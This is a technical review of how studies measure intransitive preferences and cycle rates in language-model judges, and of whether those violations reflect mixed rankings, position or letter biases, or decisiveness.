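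Brocai and Becker tested six judges on two collections of texts and counted these cases separately. True cycles made up 0.0% of triples in all 12 combinations of judge and collection. The pattern in the example, with two ties and one win, made up between 3.6% and 29.3%, and triples with two wins and a tie that contradicts them made up at most 4.9%. As with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, almost all the violations depend on the tie rule.

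### One set of verdicts, many different rates

The choice of what to count affects the rate of inconsistency as much as the tie rule does. Suppose a judge compares seven answers, ties each one with its immediate neighbours in quality, and puts every other pair in the right order. The rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what is counted.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triples that form a true cycle | 0 of 35 | 0% |
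| Triples that violate transitivity once ties count | 5 of 35 | 14% |
| Sets of four answers that contain such a triple | 16 of 35 | 46% |
| Sets of five answers that contain such a triple | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Answers in a strongly connected component | 7 of 7 | 100% |

The last measure comes from *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For each question, the judge compared answers from seven chatbots. The researchers drew an arrow between every two answers to show which one won, or a two-way arrow if the verdict changed with the order of the answers. A strongly connected component is a group of answers in which you can follow the arrows from any answer to any other. The measure counts every answer in a component of three or more, unless all the answers in it tie with one another. The reported rates were 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max and 81.51% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

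The figure of 67.96% is therefore a share of answers, averaged over five sets of questions, and not the share of triples that form cycles. A few ties between neighbours can put every answer in one component, as in the example, and so can a single tie between the best and worst of seven otherwise perfectly ordered answers. When the researchers let Qwen2.5-Max declare ties itself, its average rate rose to about 76.6%.

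Wang and colleagues count sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation of transitivity. Their judges could declare a tie, and a verdict that changed with the order of the answers was also counted as a tie. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 7.23% of sets of four and 15.22% of sets of five contained a violation. In a separate test, the judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness one at a time, and the same model had violations in 18.29% of triples and 44.65% of sets of four.

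In these results, more capable judges were not always more consistent. GPT-4o had violations in 11.70% of sets of four, more than Llama 3.1 70B. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was more consistent than the 27-billion-parameter version. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason had violations in 44.61% of sets of four, compared with 20.26% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. But ties cause most of the violations, so the differences may mainly reflect how often each judge declares a tie or changes its verdict when the answers swap places.

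### Cycles without ties

Cycle rates are lower when the judge has to choose a winner and the experimenter counts only cycles among three answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to open-ended questions. Each judge compared each pair three times at temperature 0, and the majority verdict counted. Cycles appeared in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

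Even these figures are probably higher than the share of all triples that form cycles, because Jahan and colleagues leave out triples that they call "not testable". In their example, the judge prefers B to both A and C, so the triple is transitive whichever of A and C the judge prefers. If they also leave out triples in which B loses twice, and the labels have nothing to do with quality, then coin flips would produce a cycle rate of 50% instead of the usual 25%. Under the same assumptions, the three published rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

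Taking the majority of a judge's three verdicts removes some random variation but does not correct for position bias if the two responses appear in the same order each time. The judges with more cycles were almost as accurate as those with fewer. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference on 69.4% of pairs, Llama 4 Scout on 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 68.3%.

Gupta and Kumar did not allow ties either. They gave four judges eight summaries of each of 30 documents and asked about each pair three times. Few triples were cyclic, but many documents had at least one cyclic triple. The low cycle rates are for coherence, one of four criteria, while the highest share of documents with a cyclic triple is for fluency. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low average cycle rate.

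Much of this contrast comes from the number of triples, since eight summaries make 56. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, about 36% of documents would contain a cycle. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with that rate, had cycles in 33% of documents. For Mistral Small, whose rate was 4.1%, the same calculation gives 90%, but only 50% of documents had cycles, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst one, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Choosing by coin flip would produce 14 cyclic triples on average, and fairly often 17 or more, so the judge's preferences on that document had no detectable order.

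The study's other measure of reliability is a conformal prediction set, which is the range of scores within a fixed distance of the judge's score on a five-point scale. Gupta and Kumar used human ratings to set the distance so that the range would include the human score at least 90% of the time. They interpret a wide range as a sign that a document is hard to judge. They found the widest ranges for fluency and consistency, where cycles also affected the most documents.

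That comparison between criteria is reasonable, but the method gives little information about individual documents. For a given judge and criterion, every document gets the same distance, so the width of its range depends only on how close the judge's score is to either end of the scale. If the distance is 2, a score of 3 gets a range of 1 to 5 and a score of 5 gets a range of 3 to 5.

The table brings together what the studies counted.

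| Study | Unit | Ties | Answers per pair | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Answers in a component | If the verdict changes with the order | One in each order | 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max |
| Wang and colleagues | Sets of four | If the verdict changes, or the judge declares one | One in each order | 7–32% for the four main judges |
| Brocai and Becker | Triples | If the verdict changes with the order | One in each order | 4–29%, with 0.0% true cycles |
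| Jahan and colleagues | "Testable" triples | None | Majority of three | 4.7–15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples (coherence) | None | Three | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Documents with a cycle | None | Three | 33–67% |

### Consistent within a run, different between runs

Even a correctly counted cycle rate does not show whether a judge would produce the same ranking again. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on decisions about which homeless households should receive help first and which emergency patients should be treated first. The models had to pick one of two households or patients each time.

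They measured consistency within a run by ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cyclic triples and T_max is the largest possible number. In large groups, T_max is about a quarter of all triples, so ζ is roughly 1 − 4r, where r is the share of cyclic triples. A judge with 5% cyclic triples scores about 0.8, and one that chooses at random scores about 0. They measured stability by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two runs rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

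The two measures can disagree completely. A judge that draws a random ranking at the start of each run and follows it never produces a cycle, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. A judge with fixed cyclic preferences gives the same answers every time, so its final ranking never changes. In the real cases, Llama always had the best ζ, while Qwen had the best τ. Collecting more comparisons also makes the rankings more stable without changing the expected value of ζ. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't guarantee that someone waiting for housing would get the same rank in a second run.

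### Should a good judge be inconsistent on close pairs?

Brocai and Becker argue that experimenters should expect a judge to be inconsistent on close pairs and should not reject it for that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge comparing two texts whose scores differ by 0.2 picks the better one 55% of the time. If it answers twice independently, the two answers differ about half the time. When the scores differ by 3, it picks the better text 95% of the time, and the two answers differ only 9% of the time. A well-calibrated judge, whose choice probabilities match the true differences in quality, should therefore look inconsistent whenever many of the texts are similar in quality.

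Mistakes on close pairs also do less harm to a ranking than mistakes on distant pairs. Swapping two nearly equal texts changes little, and random errors average out over many comparisons. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each agreed with a human on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less accurately than those whose errors were spread evenly.

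The main experiment used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays that people had graded. The judges were small versions of GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3. Every judge changed its verdict more often on close pairs when the order was reversed. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 9% and 46%, and 27.2% of its triples were non-transitive. Yet its ranking correlated with the human one almost as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano (0.68 against 0.69), which had 10.7% non-transitive triples.

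The calibration argument fits these results only partly. It concerns random variation between repeated answers, but the experiment measures the effect of swapping the order of the texts, mostly with models set to answer deterministically. Random errors would favour each position about equally. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict after a swap, it favoured whichever text came first in 97% of cases on the school texts, and whichever came second in 97% on the essays. Because this is position bias, a ranking that combines both orders can still be good, but the same judge could be unreliable with only one order.

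The evidence that transitivity is a poor guide to accuracy is also limited. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the rate of non-transitive triples had a correlation of −0.61 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.17). A test with only 12 data points could easily miss a useful relationship. Consistency on distant pairs was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.90, but an experimenter needs something like a human ranking to know which pairs are distant. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares the best models, which tend to be similar.

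Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, find more value in cycle rates when several judges assess the same texts. They average each judge's probabilities over both orders and count cycles among three texts, with no allowance for near-ties. Separately, they fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which all judges share one set of scores s but each judge k has its own σ_k:

P_k(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((s_A − s_B)/σ_k)).

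A larger σ_k brings a judge's probabilities closer to 1/2 and reduces its influence on the final ranking. The fitted σ_k values correlated strongly with the judges' cycle rates, and the resulting rankings agreed better with human ratings than rankings from simple averages did. A cycle rate can therefore help identify judges that should get less weight. But every judge in this model satisfies the strong condition whatever its σ_k, so the correlation does not show that the less reliable judges have cyclic preferences. They may just be less decisive, with more probabilities close enough to 1/2 for small errors to reverse the majority.

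### More orderly or more accurate?

Removing cycles does not necessarily bring a ranking closer to human judgment. Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest number of verdicts needed to eliminate all cycles. Compared with ranking by win rate, this improved agreement with human rankings of coherence for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two. Each change was equivalent to putting one more or one fewer pair of summarisation systems in the same order as the human ranking.

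Yu and colleagues tried to train a more consistent judge. They first had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 chatbots. Within each strongly connected component, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining verdicts. The share of answers in non-transitive components was 50.50%, compared with 64.28% after training on the unfiltered data. Discarding 20% of the data at random had little effect, so the improvement depends on which verdicts the filter removes.

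The filter removes position bias, among other things. If Qwen2.5-Max gave opposite verdicts in the two orders, at most one could agree with the ranking and stay in the training data. A model trained on the filtered data should change its verdict less often, which would reduce the number of ties and therefore the measured non-transitivity. The filter made the judge much more consistent, but there is little evidence that it made the judge more accurate. Agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of roughly four of the about 650 questions with human ratings.

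Wang and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and use its probabilities to resolve ties. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.70 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.10 to a tie when the answers are shown in one order, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 when the order is reversed. The standard method records a tie because A wins in the first order and B in the second. Their method, TrustJudge, adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 1.10 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so A wins. The results for the four main judges were as follows.

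| Judge | Sets of four with a violation, before | After | Agreement with human-checked verdicts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 72.06% | 78.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 75.67% | 81.68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 80.42% | 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 78.67% | 81.51% |

Breaking ties at random would produce part of both improvements. If A ties B, B ties C and A beats C, the triple always counts as a violation. If a coin flip decides each tie, a cycle forms only when B beats A and C beats B, which happens a quarter of the time. Random choices would therefore eliminate three quarters of these violations, and the rates in the table fell by 73% to 81%. The comparison is rough, because coin flips would also create cycles among answers that all tie and because a set of four can contain several violations.

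The accuracy measure has a similar problem. It counts a tie as wrong when the human-checked verdict has a winner, so replacing those ties with coin flips would get half of them right. If the smallest judge had wrongly declared a tie on about 14% of pairs, coin flips alone would produce its gain of 6.85 points. To show that the probabilities contain useful information about close pairs, TrustJudge would have to do better than coin flips on the pairs that the standard method calls ties.

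The method also changes how a judge scores a single answer. It averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely whole number. If a judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.62 and 4 a probability of 0.38, the answer receives 3.38 instead of 3. In the full version, the judge uses a 100-point scale and the researchers convert the result back to five points. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of pairs in which the scores contradict the direct comparison fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so finer scores can reduce this rate just by avoiding ties.

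The finer scores were only slightly more accurate, if at all. On the five-point scale, they were closer than the standard scores to the human-checked score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. Wang and colleagues also used both kinds of score to select training data for two smaller models. The finer scores raised the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval by 3.2 and 3.7 points, but correcting for answer length reduced these gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points. Because the test has only 805 instructions, the corrected gains are close to sampling error.

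## A test of strong stochastic transitivity on seven open-weight models

Counts of cycles and ties don't measure the size of each majority. Chawla and colleagues used those sizes to test seven models for strong stochastic transitivity, and found larger violations than sampling noise would produce. They concluded that no single ranking can explain the models' choices and proposed that each model mixes several consistent rankings. The violations are probably real, but biases towards an option's position or letter may account for some of them. A single ranking could also still explain the choices if some pairs are harder to compare than others.

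### Fifty items in each of four tasks

The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, are DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Models that reason before answering could do so, but only the final choice counted.

Two of the tasks have no correct answer. In one, the model picks the funnier of two jokes. In the other, it picks which of two types of pedestrian to sacrifice, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each item in this task is a type of pedestrian, such as an executive or a pregnant woman, and some items include a signal that makes the crossing legal or illegal. The other two tasks are factual. The model picks which of two US cities has more inhabitants in one, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life in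 the other.

Each task has 50 items, which gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four prompts. The prompts used two wordings of the question, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian".

### From win rates to excess shortfalls

The test first measures how far each triple falls short of the strong condition. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2, the shortfall is

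max{P(A,B), P(B,C)} − P(A,C),

or zero if this is negative. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the shortfall is 0.2. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfalls across triples.

This average needs a baseline, because a finite sample can show shortfalls even when the true probabilities satisfy the strong condition. For example, suppose P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are all 0.8. With 20 answers per pair, the observed P(A,C) will be lower than at least one of the other two observed values more than half the time.

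To build the baseline, the researchers give each item a Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other 49. They then plot each pair's win rate against the difference between its two Borda scores, and fit a curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall. This method is called isotonic regression. The curve has to pass through 1/2 where the difference is zero. If g is the fitted curve and b is the Borda score, the baseline chooser has

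P₀(A,B) = g(b_A − b_B).

Like any other model based on score differences, this chooser satisfies the strong condition.

The researchers then simulate 1,000 datasets from the baseline, with as many answers on each pair as the real data, and calculate the average shortfall in each. The excess shortfall is the real average minus the mean of the simulated averages. An excess of 0.03 means that the average shortfall is 3 percentage points larger than the baseline predicts.

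### Excess shortfalls in every combination

Answers pooled from several prompts could violate the strong condition just because the model ranks the items differently under different prompts. To rule this out, Chawla and colleagues repeated the whole test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, fitting a new baseline each time. The table shows the median excess shortfall across the eight combinations, but has no figure for Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives.

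| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | Populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0115 | 0.0259 | 0.0167 | 0.0192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.0240 | 0.0776 | 0.0168 | 0.0214 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0113 | 0.0329 | 0.0112 | 0.0308 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0275 | 0.0864 | 0.0241 | 0.0414 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0577 | 0.0924 | 0.0633 | 0.0771 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0379 | 0.0393 | 0.0303 | 0.0551 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0172 | 0.0859 | 0.0002 | – |

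The medians ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0924, and the excess was positive in all 216 individual tests. Moral Machine dilemmas produced the largest excess for six of the seven models. The prompt and order sometimes made a large difference. For Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine, the smallest of the eight values was 0.0131, a third of the median.

The paper's text and table differ slightly on p-values. The text defines the p-value as the share of simulated datasets whose shortfall is at least as large as the real dataset's, so it can be zero. The lowest possible value in the table is 0.001, which is what you get if you count the real dataset as one of the simulated ones. In the table, every test is significant at the 5% level, and most have a p-value of 0.001.

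The paper also reports an excess for "MST", its abbreviation for a measure of departures from a multiplicative rule, like Luce's product rule for the Bradley–Terry model. This measure is different from moderate stochastic transitivity, so the table doesn't show whether the models violate the moderate condition.

### Position and letters can produce the same violations

Testing each order separately removes differences between the orders but leaves position bias in the data. In a given test, the lower-numbered item is either always first or always second, so the bias can make a model with well-ordered preferences look disordered.

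Suppose a language model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 for items 1, 2 and 3, except that being listed first adds 1 to an item's log-odds. If the lower-numbered item is always listed first, the log-odds are 0.4 for item 1 over item 2, 0.4 for item 2 over item 3, and −0.2 for item 1 over item 3. The probabilities are about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.45, so the majority choices form a cycle even though the language model has one score per item.

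Averaging the probabilities from both orders solves this problem. The averages are 0.62 for item 3 over item 2, 0.62 for item 2 over item 1, and 0.73 for item 3 over item 1, which satisfy the strong condition. A constant position bias can never cause a violation after averaging, because the averaged probability still rises with the score difference. Chawla and colleagues averaged the orders as a further check, and their main analysis pools equal numbers of answers from both. A constant position bias is therefore not a good explanation for violations in the pooled data, but it may have inflated the figures in the table.

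The letters that label the options are harder to dismiss. Each option gets a random letter, so a response might be "K" or "R". In the published pseudocode, the program draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them for all prompts and both orders. If a model prefers K to R, that preference therefore affects every answer on that pair within a test. Collecting more answers does not average out the effect, and the baseline cannot represent it.

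Even a modest preference for one letter can affect the results. If all the items are equally good but the preferred letter adds 1 to an option's log-odds in each pair, the model picks the option with that letter 73% of the time. Because the letters are assigned at random, a quarter of triples form a majority cycle with a shortfall of 0.46, and the rest have no shortfall. The average shortfall is about 0.12 before subtracting the baseline, which is more than any excess in the table.

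The pseudocode doesn't specify how letters are assigned when the order is reversed, so it is unclear whether pooling the two orders would cancel this bias. The bias mostly cancels if the first option always gets the first letter, because each item then has each letter half the time, but it doesn't cancel if each item keeps its letter in both orders. Chawla and colleagues mention that they could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on prompts and order. Drawing new letters for every question would be a simpler solution.

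Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment showed that biases of this kind influence a model most when it is otherwise close to indifferent. That would fit the large excesses on moral dilemmas and the near absence of an excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. But a model that mixes several rankings could show the same pattern, because it is more likely to have competing rankings of moral choices than of facts it knows well.

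### The approximation behind the baseline

The baseline uses Borda scores in place of the underlying scores that a model's choices might depend on. Chawla and colleagues justify this by arguing that an item with a higher underlying score also has a higher expected Borda score, which is true for any single-score model of this type. They then conclude that if choice probabilities rise with the gap between underlying scores, the probabilities must also rise with the gap between Borda scores, but this does not follow.

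Consider a Bradley–Terry chooser with 50 items. Two have scores of 6 and 4, two have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the other 46 have a score of 0.

| Pair | Gap in underlying scores | Choice probability | Gap in Borda scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 6 and 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The top two items both beat almost everything else, so their Borda scores are nearly equal, although one beats the other 88% of the time. No curve that rises with the Borda gap can fit both pairs. The baseline would misrepresent this chooser even though the chooser's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

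The approximation works well if the underlying scores are close together, as the paper acknowledges. A model that knows the answers to a factual task is least likely to meet this condition, because it picks the larger city almost every time and its scores must be far apart. A poor fit could make the simulated shortfalls too small or too large, so it is unclear which way it biases the test. Running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry choosers would show how often it finds violations where there are none. The paper's large simulation study instead examines how well the researchers can recover the rankings in a mixture.

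The simulation method may also be unreliable in some cases. Si measured how far human choices were from the region that a mixture of choosers can reach, and found that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate sampling error, does not work for this measurement because the region has edges and corners. The region permitted by the strong condition also has edges and corners.

Finally, the baseline is narrower than the condition it tests, because some strongly transitive choosers, such as the car buyer described by Shah and colleagues, do not fit any model based on score differences. The excess therefore does not measure exactly how far a model is from satisfying the strong condition. These problems cast more doubt on the smallest excesses than on values such as 0.09, since only a very poor baseline could account for an excess that large.

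### What "random utility" covers

Chawla and colleagues write that a low p-value means the shortfall is larger than any random utility model would produce. This is true only if "random utility model" is defined narrowly. In a random utility model, each option has a value that varies from choice to choice, and the chooser picks the option with the higher value. Depending on how the values vary, such a model can violate the strong condition.

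Noise that is independent and identically distributed guarantees the strong condition. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, stress that both properties are necessary and use Efron's dice as an example. Three of the dice are enough to show the problem. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, die B has a 3 on every side, and die C has two 6s and four 2s. Each roll is independent, but A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A five ninths of the time, so this random utility model violates even the weak condition.

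The distinction matters for research on language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which Chawla and colleagues cite, fits a random utility model in which each outcome has its own average utility μ and its own variance σ². The utilities are normally distributed and independent, so

P(A,B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5. Then P(A,B) is 0.76, P(B,C) is 0.58 and P(A,C) is 0.65. The strong condition fails because 0.65 is less than 0.76, but there is only one order of average utilities. The moderate condition holds, and it always does in this model, since He and Natenzon show that normally distributed noise satisfies it even when the noise is correlated between options.

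The violations of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rule out models in which every option is equally noisy, but not the model in *Utility Engineering*. Evidence against that model would have to include violations of moderate stochastic transitivity.

He and Natenzon use "random utility model" in its broadest sense, which includes the mixture of rankings. In that sense, the explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose is itself a random utility model.

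### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The proposed explanation is that a model has several sets of scores and uses one of them for each answer. Chawla and colleagues fit up to five sets, which they call components. Component k has a weight π_k, a score θ for each item and a probability α_k of ignoring the scores and flipping a coin. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A,B) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk))].

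This differs from a simple mixture of rankings because each component also has noise. Any single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so only a combination of components can violate it.

The researchers estimate the weights with a Bayesian method that favours few components. They summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and increases as the weight spreads more evenly. On city populations, this number was about 1 for Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and between 2.18 and 4.86 for the other four models.

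DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver show how a mixture can violate the strong condition. Denver is the 19th largest US city. It ranks third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, but 41st in the component with the largest weight. To simplify, suppose the model places Denver third 41% of the time and 41st the rest of the time, and never makes random errors. Suppose also that two cities, X and Y, always rank between these positions, with X above Y. Then P(X,Y) is 1, while P(X,Denver) and P(Y,Denver) are both 0.59. The strong condition requires P(X,Denver) to be 1, so the shortfall is 0.41. The moderate condition still holds, and there is no cycle.

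According to the paper, 13.8% of triples that include Denver violate the strong condition, compared with an average of 5.7% for the dataset. Denver's higher rate fits the explanation, but both figures seem too low. In the simplified example, more than half of Denver's triples would violate the condition, and the paper's appendix gives an overall violation rate of 42% for the same model and task. The 13.8% and 5.7% may instead be average shortfalls in percentage points, which would be compatible with both the example and the 42% rate.

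Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as persistent confusion about particular items in factual tasks, and as competing values in moral dilemmas. When they fitted the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine, a component with 59% of the weight favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, while another with 26% favored doctors, executives and people who crossed legally. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the larger human one. But the human answers come from many people, who may simply disagree with each other, whereas a language model's components are supposed to exist within one chooser.

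### Better predictions, but of what?

A mixture with five sets of scores will almost always fit the data better than a model with one, so Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four and tested how well it predicted the win rates in the fifth. In most cases, it predicted at least as well as both a standard Bradley–Terry model and a version with added coin flips. The improvement was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

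This is good evidence that one Bradley–Terry score per item misses a predictable part of the models' choices. The result for city populations is less encouraging, because the Denver example comes from that task.

The predictions also don't show that the missing structure is a mixture. Both alternatives in the comparison assume that two pairs with the same score difference are equally hard to compare. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, which He and Natenzon describe, participants tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had the same area, and participants chose each over the other half the time. They picked a third, larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. These results violate the strong condition. A mixture of rankings could reproduce them, but the simpler explanation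 is that areas are harder to compare when the shapes differ.

A language model might similarly find it easier to compare two isotopes of the same element than two of different elements. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across items. The fitted model uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so it leaves out which answers came from the same ranking. They suggest looking for independent evidence of the separate rankings in the language models' written reasoning or internal activity.

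Human data provide some support for mixtures. Si reanalysed experiments on snacks and on the similarity of images, both of which violated the strong condition when she pooled the participants. Differences in people's preferences explained the choices better than differences in how hard the pairs were to compare. The explanation based on preferences was consistent with more of the real data and ruled out more randomly generated data. The same comparison on language models would be more informative than a comparison with Bradley–Terry alone.

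A simpler check is the mixture inequality, which every mixture of these components satisfies. Preferences that violate the strong condition can also violate this inequality without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences into a linear part, which one score per option can reproduce, and a cyclic part. Applied to log-odds, the linear part might be 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A cyclic part of size c adds c to the first two and subtracts c from the third. The strong condition fails once c exceeds 0.5, but the majorities form a cycle only when c exceeds 2. At c = 1, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73. The majorities still rank the options A, B, C, but 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.73 is 1.03, above the inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture can produce these choices.

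Singh and Davidov (2026) warn in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that intransitive preferences are likely but not certain when a single score per option does not fit the data.

### Violations in models with one ranking

Gemma 4 31B's results on the Moral Machine are evidence against mixing as the cause of the violations. If mixing were the cause, models with a single ranking should have little or no excess. Gemma's fitted mixture puts 100% of the weight on one component, which can't violate the strong condition, but its median excess is 0.0329 and the smallest of its eight values is 0.0235.

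On the half-life task, some models with one component also had larger excesses than models with several. OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B each had one component, with excesses of 0.0771, 0.0414 and 0.0308. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had several components but smaller excesses, of 0.0214 and 0.0192. Qwen 2.5 14B had the most components, with an effective number of 4.48, but its excess of 0.0551 was still below OLMo's. The paper also describes the fits for jokes as nearly single-ranking, yet every model had a significant excess on that task.

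The method may have missed some mixtures. In tests on simulated data, it performed poorly when many components had similar scores or when most answers were coin flips. OLMo may have learned so little about half-lives that its answers are mostly noise. Gemma 4 31B may switch between moral rankings that are too similar for the method to separate. If so, the fit is poor evidence that the model has a single moral outlook.

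Position bias could explain both findings for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled from both orders, where a constant bias cancels out and leaves one ranking. They calculated the excess of 0.0329 within single orders, where the same bias produces violations. If so, the excess should shrink sharply when the two orders are averaged. If it doesn't, the next explanations to test would be letter preferences and differences in how hard the pairs are to compare.

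## Whether violations fall as models grow

*Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025, provides the main evidence that preferences become more transitive as language models grow. For its largest models, the probability that three random options form a preference cycle is below 1%. But larger models also answer more firmly, which alone could produce most of the decline in cycles. Whether the order behind the answers also improves is much less certain.

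### Cycles among 500 outcomes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model read two outcomes at a time and replied "A" or "B" to choose the one it preferred. It answered ten times with the outcomes in each order at temperature 1, for 20 answers per pair.

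The paper measures scale by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, rather than by parameter count, which some developers keep secret. Its finding is therefore that models with higher MMLU scores have fewer cycles.

It is unclear how the researchers counted the cycles. The text refers to Appendix C for the method, but Appendix C contains robustness checks in the preprint and a list of limitations in the conference version. The cycles could be in majority choices or in single answers. (Multiplying the three choice probabilities estimates the same rate as counting single answers.)

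The conference version of *Utility Engineering* reports the log probability of a cycle as −0.484 for a simulated chooser that flips coins and −1.61 for GPT-4o. With base-10 logarithms, these are 33% and 2.5%. With natural logarithms, they are 62% and 20%, but 62% is impossibly high for coin flips, which should produce 25%. Even 33% is above that, so the measure may not be a plain share of cyclic triples. If the logarithms are base 10, GPT-4o is not among the models below 1%.

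### How much decisiveness can explain

*Utility Engineering* measures decisiveness as average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over pairs. Average confidence also rises with MMLU accuracy, and GPT-4o reaches 90.3%. The coin-flipping chooser scores 58.7% instead of 50%, because the more frequent side comes up an average of 11.8 times in 20 flips.

A simple model shows how much the cycle rate should fall from decisiveness alone. Give each option one fixed score, drawn from a normal distribution, and add fresh, normally distributed noise at every choice. Let τ be the standard deviation of the score differences divided by the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. Raising τ makes the chooser more decisive but leaves its ranking unchanged. Standard results for normal variables then give

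average confidence = 1/2 + arctan(τ)/π,

probability of a cycle in single answers = 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(τ² / (2 + 2τ²)).

The last column of the table applies the second formula to majorities of 20 answers, in which the noise is about 3.5 times smaller.

| Average confidence | Cycles in single answers | Cycles in majorities of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.7% | about 11% |
| 70% | 16.7% | about 4% |
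| 80% | 9.1% | about 1% |
| 90% | 2.6% | about 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.7% | about 0.1% |

Every chooser in the table has a perfectly consistent ranking, so the cycle rate can fall from more than 20% to less than 1% without any improvement in the ranking. Counting majority choices with only 20 answers per pair doesn't solve the problem, because an indecisive chooser's majorities are often wrong.

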